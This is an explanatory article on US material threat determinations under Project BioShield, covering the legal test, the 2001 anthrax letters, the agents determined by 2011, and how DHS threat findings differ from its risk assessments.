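# Material threat determinations under Project BioShield: official findings of danger made before an attack

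## Why the United States makes threat findings before an attack

A material threat determination is a formal finding by the US Secretary of Homeland Security that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent threatens the American population seriously enough to affect national security. The Secretary can make it without any attack, outbreak or state of emergency. The determination is the first legal step toward buying drugs and vaccines against the agent under Project BioShield, a federal program begun in 2004 that pays companies for medicines that may never be needed.

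The simplest example is anthrax, a disease caused by the bacterium *Bacillus anthracis*, which forms long-lived spores that a capable person can prepare as a powder. On January 20, 2004, more than two years after someone sent anthrax through the US mail, Secretary of Homeland Security Tom Ridge determined that anthrax presented a material threat. The finding did not predict another attack. In 2008, when a later Secretary had to decide whether there was a significant potential for an anthrax emergency, he concluded from the existing determination only that there was a "non-negligible possibility" that a heightened risk of attack would arise (Department of Homeland Security, 2008).

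A material threat determination is a hazard finding, an official statement that something could do grave harm, without an estimate of how likely that harm is. Similarly, a poison label on a bottle shows that the contents can harm a person, but not how likely anyone is to drink them.

A CBRN agent is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent that someone could use to harm people. Examples include the smallpox virus, nerve gas, botulinum toxin (a bacterial poison that paralyzes the muscles) and the radiation from a nuclear device. A medical countermeasure is a medical product for dealing with exposure to such an agent. It is usually a vaccine, a drug or an antidote, but diagnostic tests also count.

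### The anthrax letters of 2001

Project BioShield grew out of the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001. One week after the September 11 attacks, someone in or around Trenton, New Jersey, mailed envelopes of anthrax spores to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the editor of the *New York Post*. Two more, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Investigators recovered those four, and the pattern of illness in Florida suggested at least one other that nobody found.

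*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (2002) describes 22 cases of anthrax identified by federal, state and local health officials. Eleven people had inhalational anthrax, which is caught by breathing in spores, and five of them died. The other eleven had the skin form and survived. Twelve of the 22 were mail handlers. The contaminated envelopes mailed in October had passed through high-speed sorting machines, which may have thrown spores into the air, and at least 25 facilities that received mail from the main Washington sorting center later tested positive. Investigators never established where one patient, a woman who worked in a Manhattan hospital stockroom, was exposed.

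All nine people in the first cluster of cases had fallen ill before a laboratory identified the bacterium in a Florida patient on October 3. Doctors therefore recognized the attack about two weeks after it began, and any medicine that could help had to be on hand by then.

Every sample that laboratories tested from the 2001 anthrax attacks was susceptible to common antibiotics, including ciprofloxacin and doxycycline. Senator Daschle's staff recognized the danger when they opened their envelope on October 15, and exposed workers started antibiotics quickly. Nasal swabs found spores in 28 of the 625 people who might have inhaled them in the building. Yet all five people who fell ill in the Washington area worked in contaminated postal facilities, and none was on the Senate staff. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much each group inhaled, but it fits the view that early treatment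 saved lives.

Many other agents lacked a vaccine, a treatment or both. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, a legislative history from August 2004, noted that botulinum toxin, plague, tularemia and many viral hemorrhagic fevers (a group that includes Ebola) had no licensed vaccine, and that smallpox and the hemorrhagic fevers had no specific treatment. Ricin, a deadly toxin, had no approved treatment or preventive. It was found at a South Carolina postal facility in October 2003 and in a Senate office in February 2004, while Congress was still considering the bill.

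### A product without customers

*Project BioShield* (Gottron, 2011) reports that, to explain the gap, pharmaceutical industry representatives argued that these diseases are so rare that companies saw little reason to invest the millions of dollars needed to bring a treatment to market. In *Remarks on Project BioShield in Bethesda, Maryland* (2003), President George W. Bush similarly told scientists at the National Institutes of Health that the country could already make some of the vaccines and drugs it needed but had had little reason to do so.

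The industry had an interest in this diagnosis because it pointed toward a federal promise to buy, but the logic is hard to fault. Smallpox no longer circulates anywhere, so a smallpox vaccine has almost no customers unless governments buy it. The White House's *President Details Project BioShield* (2003), a fact sheet on the proposal, observed that the smallpox vaccines then available differed little from those of the 1960s, although the treatment of heart disease and many cancers had changed greatly since then.

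Lack of demand was probably only one of the obstacles to developing countermeasures. The Congressional Research Service also cited companies' fear of lawsuits from people whom a countermeasure might injure, and the little success of an earlier Defense Department effort to develop such products. A guaranteed buyer does not reduce the risk of lawsuits or make a difficult vaccine easier to develop.

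If the government was to be the customer, it had to choose its purchases years ahead, because a new drug or vaccine can take most of a decade to develop. A law that released money only after an attack would release it too late for any product that didn't already exist. Officials therefore needed a way to release money earlier, based on the harm an agent could do. They also had to be selective, because no fund could cover every substance that can kill people. A finding about the agent, made in advance by a named official, meets both needs.

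### From the 2003 proposal to the 2004 Act

Bush (2003) announced Project BioShield in his State of the Union address on January 28 and asked for almost $6 billion. He said Americans had to assume that their enemies would use diseases as weapons, and that "we must act before the dangers are upon us." In the same speech, less than two months before the invasion of Iraq, he rejected waiting until a threat is imminent. Preparing medicines is a far milder step than going to war, but the reasoning about timing was similar, and it had wide support in Washington in early 2003.

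Ridge and Tommy Thompson, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, sent Congress a draft bill on February 26, 2003, according to HHS's *Project BioShield* (2004). The House passed its version on July 16 by 421 votes to 2, and the Senate passed its own on May 19, 2004, by 99 to 0. The House accepted the Senate's text by 414 to 2 on July 14, and Bush signed it a week later.

These votes suggest there was little disagreement over the aim. The main dispute was over control of the money. The administration wanted a permanent appropriation with no fixed ceiling, which the President could spend at his discretion outside the yearly budget process. Congress instead set a fixed sum for ten years in a separate spending law of October 1, 2003, well before it finished the BioShield bill. The money was therefore already available when Ridge made his anthrax finding in January 2004, six months before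 the BioShield Act became law. This helps explain why the finding came before the Act that the department later cited as the authority for it.

The *Project BioShield Act* (2004) also extended the program to chemical, radiological and nuclear agents, whereas the spending law had covered only biological attack. The White House fact sheet had described the two Secretaries as working together to identify the countermeasures the country needed, based on likely threats, research opportunities and public health. The Act instead gave the judgment about the threat to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the judgment about health to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, though each must consult the other at several points.

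The first of those assignments was somewhat risky because the Department of Homeland Security was still new. The question in the title of a June 2003 House hearing was whether the department had the tools to determine which biological threats were most serious. The Act authorized money for more analysts of biological and chemical terrorism and for secure facilities for reading classified intelligence, which suggests that some members doubted the department had what it needed. Congress also dropped a House provision that would have let the government develop countermeasures itself, leaving the program dependent on private companies.

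The Act as passed has three main provisions:

- It gives Health and Human Services faster procedures for hiring experts, awarding research grants and other spending on CBRN countermeasures.
- It guarantees companies a federal market, by letting the government commit itself to buying a countermeasure that still needs several years of development.
- It lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services temporarily authorize the emergency use of products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, has not approved.

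The material threat determination is part of the government's guarantee of a market for medical countermeasures. In *Remarks on Signing the Project BioShield Act of 2004*, Bush (2004) described the government as "a willing buyer", and the determination establishes which agents it may buy countermeasures against.

### Who does what

According to PHEMCE's *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, the department leads the threat and risk assessments on which the government bases its countermeasure requirements, and its Secretary makes the material threat determinations. The department may use intelligence at any level of classification. It does not develop medicines or negotiate with the companies that make them.

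The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) judges what exposure to an agent would do to public health, decides whether the country needs a countermeasure, and negotiates the contracts. It also includes the National Institutes of Health, which fund much of the early research, and the FDA. Dividing the work between two departments is useful because intelligence analysts are poor judges of vaccines and physicians rarely know what a terrorist group is trying to obtain. However, it means that two large departments have to agree before the government can act.

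Within HHS, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) oversees all Project BioShield contracts and supports products through the late, expensive stages of development. A smaller HHS office, the Office of Research and Development Coordination, managed the program's acquisitions in 2004. Congress created BARDA in 2006 in response to what Gottron calls perceived problems with how HHS was buying countermeasures.

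The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), an interagency body that HHS leads and that includes DHS, sets countermeasure needs and priorities across the government. Its list of high-priority threats overlaps only partly with the Secretary of Homeland Security's determinations. According to *PHEMCE Priority Threats*, a page from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, a threat can qualify because the Secretary has found it material, or because PHEMCE's leaders think it could threaten the nation's health security, even if the Secretary has made no determination.

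The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal store of medicines, vaccines and supplies for emergencies. Congress founded it as the National Pharmaceutical Stockpile in a spending law for 1999, renamed it in 2002, moved it to the new Department of Homeland Security later that year, and returned it to HHS through the BioShield Act. Part of the stockpile may not be in a warehouse, since the law also counts contracts under which vendors agree to supply goods to the government. The locations of the physical stocks are secret, and the BioShield Act protects them from freedom-of-information requests.

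DHS assesses an agent, and its Secretary decides whether the agent is a material threat. If so, HHS considers what exposure would do to the population, whether a countermeasure is necessary, and whether a suitable product exists or is close enough to completion. HHS then contracts with a company to deliver the product to the stockpile. The government cannot begin buying against an agent until a determination is in place, as the trade publication The Pink Sheet reported in *BioShield Starts Process For Countermeasure Acquisition For Four Bioterror Threats*. A determination does not require a purchase, and HHS may conclude that an agent on the Secretary's list needs no new countermeasure.

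## What the law requires before an agent is called a material threat

The legal test is in the section of the U.S. Code that also governs the Strategic National Stockpile (*The Public Health and Welfare*, section 247d-6b). The Secretary of Homeland Security must assess "current and emerging threats" of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents and determine which of them "present a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security."

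Congress has amended the section in seven different years since 2004, changing the payment terms, the size of the fund and the reports that officials owe to its committees. It has never changed the test, so the Secretary still applies the wording of U.S. Congress' *Project BioShield Act of 2004* (2004).

### The test, phrase by phrase

The Secretary must assess threats and make determinations "on an ongoing basis", but Congress set no deadline for assessing any particular agent and no interval for reassessing it. The Secretary can therefore add an agent in any year, but can also leave one unexamined for a long time. A company or scientist who thinks the Secretary has overlooked an agent has no procedure for requesting a determination.

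The phrase "current and emerging threats" lets the Secretary act on an agent that nobody can yet use effectively, such as a bacterium that someone might soon be able to engineer. The law covers only the four kinds of agent, so a cyberattack or a conventional bomb cannot be the subject of a determination, even if it could kill many people. Congress named no specific agents within the four kinds and left that choice to the Secretary.

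The Secretary judges the agent itself. The legal test does not require evidence that a particular group has the agent, wants it or could spread it, though such evidence may well influence the Secretary's decision.

Congress did not define "material," the vaguest word in the test. Lawyers generally call a fact material if it is important enough to affect a decision, and the word probably means something similar here. The threat must also be to the population. Foot-and-mouth disease could ruin American cattle farming, but it would fail the test because it hardly ever infects people.

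An earlier version of the bill, in the House Select Committee on Homeland Security's July 2003 report *Project BioShield Act of 2003*, did not include the words "sufficient to affect national security." It required only that an agent "present a material threat against the United States population." Under that wording, a Secretary might have made a case for common food poisoning, which kills Americans every year. The added words exclude most ordinary public health problems, but "affect" is not a very demanding standard. Congress did not require grave damage to national security or a minimum number of casualties.

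### Consultation, secrecy and notice

The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the head of HHS and, where it makes sense, the leaders of other agencies. The House bill had mentioned only the other agencies, and the final Act added the requirement to consult HHS. The Secretary of Homeland Security can still make the determination if HHS objects.

The law also does not define consultation, and practice has been uneven. *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, examined how DHS had prepared 17 material threat assessments between 2004 and 2010. These are the classified studies behind the determinations. The report found that DHS had involved other agencies in at least four different ways. DHS held an early discussion with HHS for most of the studies and also held one or two workshops for some, but it did neither for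 one.

This does not show that DHS broke the law. A DHS official told the auditors that when there was no workshop, staff contacted experts at other agencies directly. But HHS officials said they had generally not been involved in the key decisions. In 2008 DHS drafted an agreement between the two departments on issuing statements about material threats. HHS declined to sign it, partly because it was concerned about how much influence it had over the assumptions and data. DHS officials also correctly noted that nobody had required them to write down their procedures.

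The law is firmer about intelligence. The Secretary must use all relevant information to which the department is entitled, whatever its classification. Congress worded this as a duty, though it is usually described as a right of access, so a Secretary who ignored a relevant secret report would be breaking the law. Outsiders can rarely check the reasoning, however, because the evidence that decided the matter may be secret.

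After making a determination, both Secretaries must promptly notify four congressional committees, two in each chamber. In 2019 Congress added a requirement that it be sent all current determinations every year, and in 2022 it set the date at March 15. The committees can ask questions or withhold money, but this provision gives them no power to block or reverse a determination.

These requirements do not include a duty to inform the public. The 2003 House bill would have required each notice to be in unclassified form, with a classified version if necessary. The final Act dropped that sentence and requires only notice that a determination has been made. Since 2006, HHS has had to set up a process for publishing its assessments of which countermeasures are available, leaving out anything that would reveal a weakness in public health defenses. Congress has never asked DHS to set up a similar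 process for its threat findings.

### Terrorist attacks and natural disease

The Act's wording may suggest that a threat finding by the Homeland Security Secretary must concern terrorism. Its long title describes agents "that may be used in a terrorist attack against the United States", and the word "against" in the test suggests something that one person does to another.

Changes between the House bill and the Act suggest that a material threat need not involve an attack. The House bill would have required HHS to study the consequences of an agent's "use against the United States population". The Act refers instead to "exposure", which can happen without an attacker. The House bill would also have limited the fund to products connected with terrorism, warfare or a catastrophic event, but the Act omits that condition.

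The House committee had already read its own, narrower bill fairly broadly. It expected both Secretaries to treat the threat of terrorist use as "a significant factor." It also encouraged them to consider antibiotic-resistant organisms and fast-spreading viruses that lack effective countermeasures, noting that these could affect national security "whether by terrorists or through natural conditions." Its reason was practical, since a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which works against many kinds of bacteria, would be useful against several possible weapons.

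A committee report is only modest evidence of what Congress meant, and this one is weaker than most because the House later accepted the Senate's text. Still, the report is consistent with the final wording. Congress wrote the law with terrorists in mind but did not limit it to them.

### What the test leaves out

The law doesn't require the Secretary to wait for an incident, find that an attack is imminent or estimate how likely one is before calling an agent a material threat.

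There is also no published numerical standard. DHS estimates in its assessments how many people an attack would expose, but Congress did not say how many would be enough, and the law does not require DHS to choose a figure or disclose one. Two Secretaries could therefore lawfully reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate.

Finally, a determination has no expiry date, and Congress provided no procedure for withdrawing one. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because the House bill that created the determination included both for emergency-use declarations, which it also created and which let doctors use unapproved medicines. The bill limited those declarations to one year unless HHS renewed them, and required HHS to publish each one and give reasonable notice before ending it.

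The law's drafters had a good reason not to give these findings an expiry date. A product can qualify for purchase while it is still up to ten years from approval (eight years under the 2004 Act), and a first contract can last up to ten years. A company would be foolish to begin such a long project if the finding that justified it might soon lapse.

A determination can remain in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. Intelligence about a hostile program may turn out to be wrong, or an agent may prove much harder to spread than analysts thought. The Secretary can probably withdraw a determination, since the duty to determine which agents are material threats is a continuing one. The yearly list to Congress also covers "current" determinations, which implies that some could lapse. But no one has to review old determinations by a set date, and officials have little to gain politically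 from announcing that an agent such as plague is less of a threat.

### How a public health emergency differs

A material threat determination differs from the more familiar public health emergency declaration, which responds to a present situation, as HHS's declaration for COVID-19 did. The Secretary of HHS may declare an emergency under a neighboring section of the same law if a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or if one otherwise exists, as in a serious outbreak or a bioterrorist attack. The declaration lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, and the Secretary can end it sooner.

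| | Material threat determination | Public health emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Health and Human Services |
| Subject | An agent that could do grave harm | A situation that exists now |
| Duration | No time limit | 90 days, renewable |
| Main use | Preparing medicines years ahead | Responding faster to the emergency |

The durations differ because emergency powers should end when an outbreak does, while the smallpox virus's ability to kill people doesn't change from one quarter to the next. Asking the Secretary to confirm it every 90 days would serve little purpose.

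A material threat determination and an emergency declaration can each exist without the other. The United States can have a determination for an agent for decades without a single case of the disease, and HHS can declare an emergency after a hurricane, which is not a CBRN agent. A determination therefore does not mean that an emergency is under way.

### The record up to 2011

DHS began with anthrax. When the government started the process of buying countermeasures, The Pink Sheet reported determinations for four threats: anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological or nuclear devices.

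GAO counted 14 determinations as of June 2011, from the 17 agents DHS had assessed. The four original threats account for five of the 14 because radiological and nuclear agents had separate entries by then.

| Agent | Disease or harm | Position in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| *Bacillus anthracis* | Anthrax | January 20, 2004 |
| *Variola major* | Smallpox | One of the four original threats |
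| *Clostridium botulinum* toxin | Botulism | One of the four original threats |
| Radiological agents | Radiation injury, for example from a "dirty bomb" | One of the four original threats, together with nuclear devices |
| Nuclear agents | Blast, burns and radiation injury | One of the four original threats, together with radiological devices |
| Multidrug-resistant *Bacillus anthracis* | Anthrax that several antibiotics cannot treat | Added by June 2011 |
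| *Yersinia pestis* | Plague | Added by June 2011 |
| *Francisella tularensis* | Tularemia | Added by June 2011 |
| *Burkholderia mallei* | Glanders, mainly a disease of horses | Added by June 2011 |
| *Burkholderia pseudomallei* | Melioidosis, caught from soil and water | Added by June 2011 |
| *Rickettsia prowazekii* | Typhus, which lice spread | Added by June 2011 |
| Ebola virus | Hemorrhagic fever | Added by June 2011 |
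| Marburg virus | Hemorrhagic fever | Added by June 2011 |
| Junin virus | Hemorrhagic fever found in Argentina | Added by June 2011 |

DHS's approval rate of 14 out of 17 is weak evidence of how strict the test is, because DHS does not assess agents at random. Before most of the studies, it discussed with HHS whether a new one was needed, so harmless or impractical agents would mostly have been excluded before they could be counted.

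More surprisingly, the list contains no chemical agents, although the statute names chemicals first. By June 2011, HHS had modeled the medical consequences of attacks with five classes of chemical: blood agents (such as cyanide), pulmonary agents, vesicants (which blister the skin) and two kinds of nerve agent. HHS builds these models from the exposure figures in the corresponding DHS assessments. It is therefore plausible that some or all of the three agents without a determination were chemical, but GAO did not name them. It is also unclear whether the Secretary had decided against them or had not yet decided.

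### Additions since 2011

Later additions are harder to trace. The yearly list sent to Congress should identify them, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

An agent's presence on PHEMCE's public list of high-priority threats does not show that it has a material threat determination, since the list also includes agents without one. This matters most for chemicals. According to notes on federal drug rules on Global & Disaster Medicine, a University of Toledo blog, PHEMCE added more chemical agents to the list after considering recent use of chemicals as weapons, accidental releases, the availability of the agents in industry and the health effects of exposure. Those are sensible grounds for concern, but PHEMCE's reasons for listing an agent are not findings by the Secretary.

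Two kinds of government decision are better evidence. One is the award of a voucher that entitles a company to faster review of another drug. Congress created this voucher in 2016, and according to FDA's *21st Century Cures Act*, a company can earn it only with a product against an agent that DHS has determined to be a material threat. An award therefore implies that a determination exists, even if DHS never announced it.

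A product normally qualifies for purchase from the special reserve fund, the money set aside for Project BioShield, only if it works against an agent with a determination. But people often overlook the second of the U.S. Code's two alternative definitions of a security countermeasure, under which a product qualifies if the FDA has authorized it for emergency use. Read literally, this would let HHS buy such a product without any threat finding. The usual summary, that no determination means no purchase, is therefore slightly too strong as a statement of the law, though it is accurate for medicines that the government orders in advance.

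### Anthrax and ricin

A determination does not require a prior attack. The one for anthrax came after the letters of 2001, but nobody had attacked Americans with Marburg virus or set off a nuclear device in an American city in the years before the determinations for those threats.

The finding that anthrax could affect national security makes more sense as a judgment about what a larger release of spores would do than as one based on the letters alone, which killed five people, far fewer than many ordinary diseases do. The attack did show that someone could obtain, prepare and send the spores.

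DHS can issue a determination without a prior incident, and it may not issue one even after an incident. Ricin was found in a Senate office two weeks after the anthrax determination, but it was not among the 14 agents with determinations in June 2011. DHS has not publicly explained why, but the likely reason is that ricin is much less suited to harming very large numbers of people.

### Smallpox

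A material threat need not be a likely one, and smallpox is the clearest example. The only known stocks of the virus are in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. An outbreak could begin only if someone stole the virus, released it from a hidden stock, made it from scratch or let it escape by accident.

The smallpox determination is easy to defend under the wording of the law. Most people alive today have no immunity to smallpox, and the virus spreads from person to person, so even a small release could become a national crisis. The determination is legally sound even if a release is unlikely, because the Secretary does not have to consider whether an attack is probable.

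Smallpox also has a separate provision in the same section. HHS must make sure that the stockpile holds enough smallpox vaccine for the country's health security, and this duty does not depend on the Secretary of Homeland Security's finding, so the government could have bought smallpox vaccine without a determination. The determination added access to the BioShield money, including for newer products.

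In 2010, years after the determination, DHS began another assessment of smallpox at the request of HHS. It had not finished by May 2011. Under the "ongoing" duty, the two departments reconsidered what an attack would look like while the finding stayed in force.

### Drug-resistant anthrax

DHS has made two determinations for one species, *Bacillus anthracis*. On a plain reading, the first, made in 2004, already covered resistant strains because they belong to the same species, so HHS could presumably have bought a drug against them under that finding.

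The second makes sense in terms of treatment. Much of the government's planning for anthrax relies on quickly handing out the common antibiotics that worked in 2001. That plan could fail against a resistant strain, and the country would need different drugs. DHS seems willing to define an "agent" by the medical problem it creates as well as by its scientific name. This is close to what the House committee encouraged in 2003, when it mentioned antibiotic-resistant organisms.

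The number of determinations is a poor measure of the number of dangers, because DHS issued one determination for all radiological materials and two for anthrax.

### A natural pandemic virus

A new virus that spread naturally around the world could meet every part of the test. It would be a biological agent and would threaten the population, and a severe enough pandemic would affect national security by disabling the workforce and the armed forces. The Act refers to exposure without specifying its cause.

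A germ's natural origin has clearly not prevented a determination. Nearly all the germs on the 2011 list cause natural disease somewhere, and Ebola had already caused several outbreaks in Africa. But DHS seems to have chosen them because an enemy might use them. According to GAO, the department asks intelligence officials to describe plausible attacks by terrorists who want as many casualties as possible, then estimates how many people those attacks would expose. A virus that no attacker is spreading doesn't fit easily into such a study.

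Influenza was not on the list in June 2011, although the 2009 H1N1 pandemic had only recently ended. Its absence supports this reading and suggests that DHS has used its power more narrowly than the law allows. The evidence is not conclusive, because influenza vaccine has a large commercial market and the government had other programs for pandemic influenza, so a determination might have added little. The law's wording later became a practical issue with COVID-19.

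### Illicit fentanyl

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order designating illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, and a few milligrams can kill. It has been the main cause of tens of thousands of American overdose deaths a year.

The order was not a material threat determination, because Congress gave that decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must first consult HHS. A President's use of the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" does not make the special reserve fund available. The order was also aimed mainly at the people who make and smuggle the drug, whereas a determination is a step toward buying medicines.

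Fentanyl was not on the 2011 list, and the order did not add it. A later determination would have required notice to the four committees and an entry in the next March list, but no public announcement. The lack of an official statement since December 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the Secretary has made no such determination.

The wording of the law would allow the Secretary to make a material threat determination for fentanyl, which is a chemical agent, plainly threatens the population, and has been declared a matter of national security by a President. It is less clear whether overdose deaths should count, because they happen one at a time, through a drug trade whose sellers do not want to kill their customers. If "exposure" includes overdoses, fentanyl meets the test many times over, but the same argument might then extend to other street drugs, and the limit that Congress added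 in 2004 would be much weaker.

A deliberate release is plausible and closer to what DHS normally studies. In October 2002 Russian forces used a gas containing relatives of fentanyl to end a siege in a Moscow theater, and more than a hundred hostages died. A determination based on that kind of event would fit with the rest of the list.

In either case, the effect on buying might be small. Before HHS spends BioShield money on a product, it must consider whether the product lacks a significant commercial market. Naloxone, the standard opioid antidote, already has one, and pharmacies sell it over the counter. A determination for fentanyl would be more useful for products that ordinary customers have little reason to buy, such as an antidote designed to treat hundreds of people at once after a gas attack.

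## The difference between a threat finding and an estimate of risk

The Department of Homeland Security has determined that smallpox and radiological "dirty bombs" are both material threats, but these determinations do not indicate which one an attacker is more likely to use. People usually call something a threat when they think it might well happen. The department uses the word more loosely in its determinations than when it calculates risk.

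### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

The DHS *Risk Lexicon* (2010), a dictionary of terms for the department's staff, defines a threat as a person, thing, event or action that could do harm. A vulnerability is a feature that leaves a target open to harm, such as an unguarded air intake on a large building. A consequence is the effect of an event, commonly measured in casualties, economic loss, damage to an organization's mission and psychological effects. Risk is the potential for an unwanted outcome, and it depends on how likely the outcome is and on its consequences.

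To calculate a risk, analysts usually turn the first two terms into probabilities. Threat becomes the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack, given what the adversary wants and is able to do. Vulnerability becomes the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. The usual formula is then:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) illustrates vulnerability with the levees and flood walls of New Orleans. Their vulnerability is the chance that they fail once a storm surge has arrived, which is separate from how often such storms come.

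One of the lexicon's examples gives a 5% chance that someone attempts an attack. Guards fail to stop an attempt 10% of the time, and security equipment fails 30% of the time, so 3% of attempts succeed. The overall chance of a successful attack is 3% of 5%, or 0.15%. An analyst would multiply that figure by the expected damage to get the risk.

The lexicon's entry for "threat" covers both something that could do harm and the probability that someone attempts an attack. A material threat determination uses the first meaning. Readers who assume the second will wrongly think that the Secretary has found an attack likely.

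DHS also distinguishes a threat, which is directed at a target, from a hazard, which is not. Anthrax spores in the soil of a cattle pasture are a hazard, while spores in an envelope addressed to a senator are a threat. The term "hazard finding" covers both.

### The objection from HHS

In June 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) formally complained that a draft GAO report described several kinds of study as "risk assessments", including the material threat assessments behind the determinations. HHS said that a material threat assessment evaluates threat, which is only one component of risk, because it "does not include an assessment of the probability or likelihood" that anyone will use the agent. HHS had raised the point before, and GAO had answered that it preferred to use "risk" in a more generic way.

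In its published reply, GAO conceded that a material threat assessment does not contain every element of risk, but argued that the government's studies together do. It said that the material threat assessments cover threat and vulnerability, and that HHS's models of illness and death cover vulnerability and consequence. It also counted DHS's terrorism risk assessments among these studies. GAO clarified some of its wording but continued to call all of them risk assessments.

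HHS was right about the definition, because a material threat assessment assumes an attack and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to attempt one. GAO's answer reasonably describes all the information the government holds, but it works only if someone combines the studies, and DHS can make a determination without combining them.

### What the word "plausible" adds

A material threat determination differs slightly from a pure hazard finding because DHS bases its assessments only on attack scenarios that intelligence officials consider plausible, not on every way an agent could kill people.

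DHS issues findings only for agents that someone could plausibly use in an attack, which excludes some dangerous substances. A toxin might be deadly in microgram doses, but if nobody outside a few state laboratories could make enough of it or keep it stable in the air, an attack on a city with it would probably not be plausible. A finding based on hazard alone would still include the toxin.

A scenario must be plausible, which sets a minimum likelihood somewhere above zero. This requirement does not distinguish a barely feasible attack from one that a capable group is already preparing.

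The scenarios must also have high consequences, so a typical attack with an agent would probably be smaller than the one DHS studied, as the anthrax letters were. An analyst who multiplied the exposures in the DHS scenario by the likelihood of an attack of any size would overstate the risk.

The plausibility requirement comes from DHS's practice. Congress did not include it in the legal test, so a future Secretary could probably apply it more loosely.

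### Two agents with the same exposure

An example with invented numbers shows how much a determination can leave out. Suppose an attack with either of two agents would expose 100,000 people. The chance of a successful attack each year is 1 in 50 for Agent A and 1 in 5,000 for Agent B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed in one attack | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly likelihood of an attack | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
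| Expected exposures per year | 2,000 | 20 |

The last row is the number of exposures multiplied by the likelihood. It is a long-run average, and in nearly every year the actual number would be zero for both agents. If exposure to the two agents is equally harmful, the expected harm from Agent A is a hundred times greater.

The Secretary could lawfully determine that both agents are material threats, because both attacks are plausible and would expose the same number of people. The two determinations would have the same legal effect. A buyer with enough money for only one drug would also need an estimate of the risk from each agent.

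### The terrorism risk assessments

DHS estimates the likelihood of an attack in a different set of studies, its terrorism risk assessments. Three presidential directives called for these assessments, which compare many agents by combining the likelihood of an attack with its consequences. By June 2011, according to GAO, DHS had issued seven of them. Three covered biological agents, two covered chemical agents, and two combined the different kinds of agent. A separate assessment of radiological and nuclear agents was due that year.

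The method starts with judgments, partly from the intelligence agencies, about what terrorists are likely to do. Analysts add estimates of how vulnerable American population centers are, and a computer then works through millions of hypothetical attacks. DHS at first updated the assessments every two years but later decided to update them every four.

DHS completed the first biological assessment on January 31, 2006, and published the report that October, according to the National Academies. It covered 28 agents. Experts gave probabilities for terrorists' decisions, and DHS put those probabilities into an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible next step with its own probability.

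The results did not appear as expected deaths per year. DHS instead divided the risk from each agent by the total for all the agents:

Relative risk of an agent = expected consequences of that agent ÷ total expected consequences of all agents

If Agents A and B were the only two in the assessment, A would account for about 99% of the risk and B for about 1%. Those shares would stay the same if both attacks became ten times less likely, but expected exposures would fall from 2,020 a year to 202. Relative risk can therefore help officials decide which agent to deal with first, but not whether either one justifies the cost.

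### The 2008 critique

In 2006 DHS asked the National Research Council to review its new method. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identified mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, probability models that were needlessly complicated, and far more detail than the data could support. It also questioned how DHS had modeled terrorists' behavior.

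The last of these criticisms was the most fundamental. Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can watch what a government does and change their plans. In a January 2008 draft, which DHS quoted at length in its reply, the committee argued that the likelihood of a terrorist's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input." DHS had asked experts for these probabilities and put them into the model. The committee wanted a model that would predict terrorists' choices from their aims and the defenses they could see.

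This matters when the government buys medicines. Suppose, in the example of the two agents, that everyone exposed falls ill and the government stockpiles a drug that prevents nine in ten of the illnesses from Agent A. If the likelihoods stay fixed, the expected number of illnesses falls from 2,020 a year to 220, and the purchase looks excellent. But if every group that would have used Agent A learns about the drug and successfully switches to Agent B, the number returns to 2,020, and the purchase has changed only which agent is used.

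Complete switching is an extreme case. The DHS lexicon calls switching "threat shifting" and says it can use up attackers' time and resources or push them toward a less harmful attack. A defense can therefore be worthwhile even if some attackers find a way around it, but the lexicon also says it may steer them toward something worse. A model with fixed probabilities cannot estimate either effect.

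The draft also objected to the use of relative risk, because dividing each risk by the total hides information that decision makers need. It called for simpler models of contagious disease and for estimates of economic, environmental and agricultural losses. Its most serious recommendation was that officials not base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the deficiencies.

### How DHS answered

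DHS (2008) rejected that conclusion in a long technical reply to the draft. The committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report in early 2007, and DHS thought the committee had already known most of what it later criticized. DHS admitted one mathematical error but said it had not affected the results. It also argued that the committee had reviewed the wrong disease model, one that DHS was considering for 2008. The 2006 assessment had used a model of that type for only six of its 28 agents.

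DHS had two main arguments about adaptive terrorists. The first was that its experts had already taken the terrorists' intelligence into account, because they discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. This is a fair answer to the charge that DHS had treated terrorists as if they chose at random, but it does not deal with the stockpile example. An expert's estimate may reflect how terrorists see today's defenses, but it stays the same when the government buys a new drug.

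DHS's second argument was stronger. The committee's alternative models assumed that terrorists would choose whichever attack did the most damage. DHS pointed out that even the US government, after years of developing computer models, could not always predict the effects of a biological attack. A terrorist group would know much less and might well choose a less damaging attack. A realistic model would need data on the damage terrorists expected to cause, which DHS did not have.

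DHS also defended its use of relative risk, noting that White House staff had told the committee that rankings were useful to them and that DHS could restore the original figures by not dividing by the total. Because the problem was so easy to fix, the decision to leave the figures out is harder to justify.

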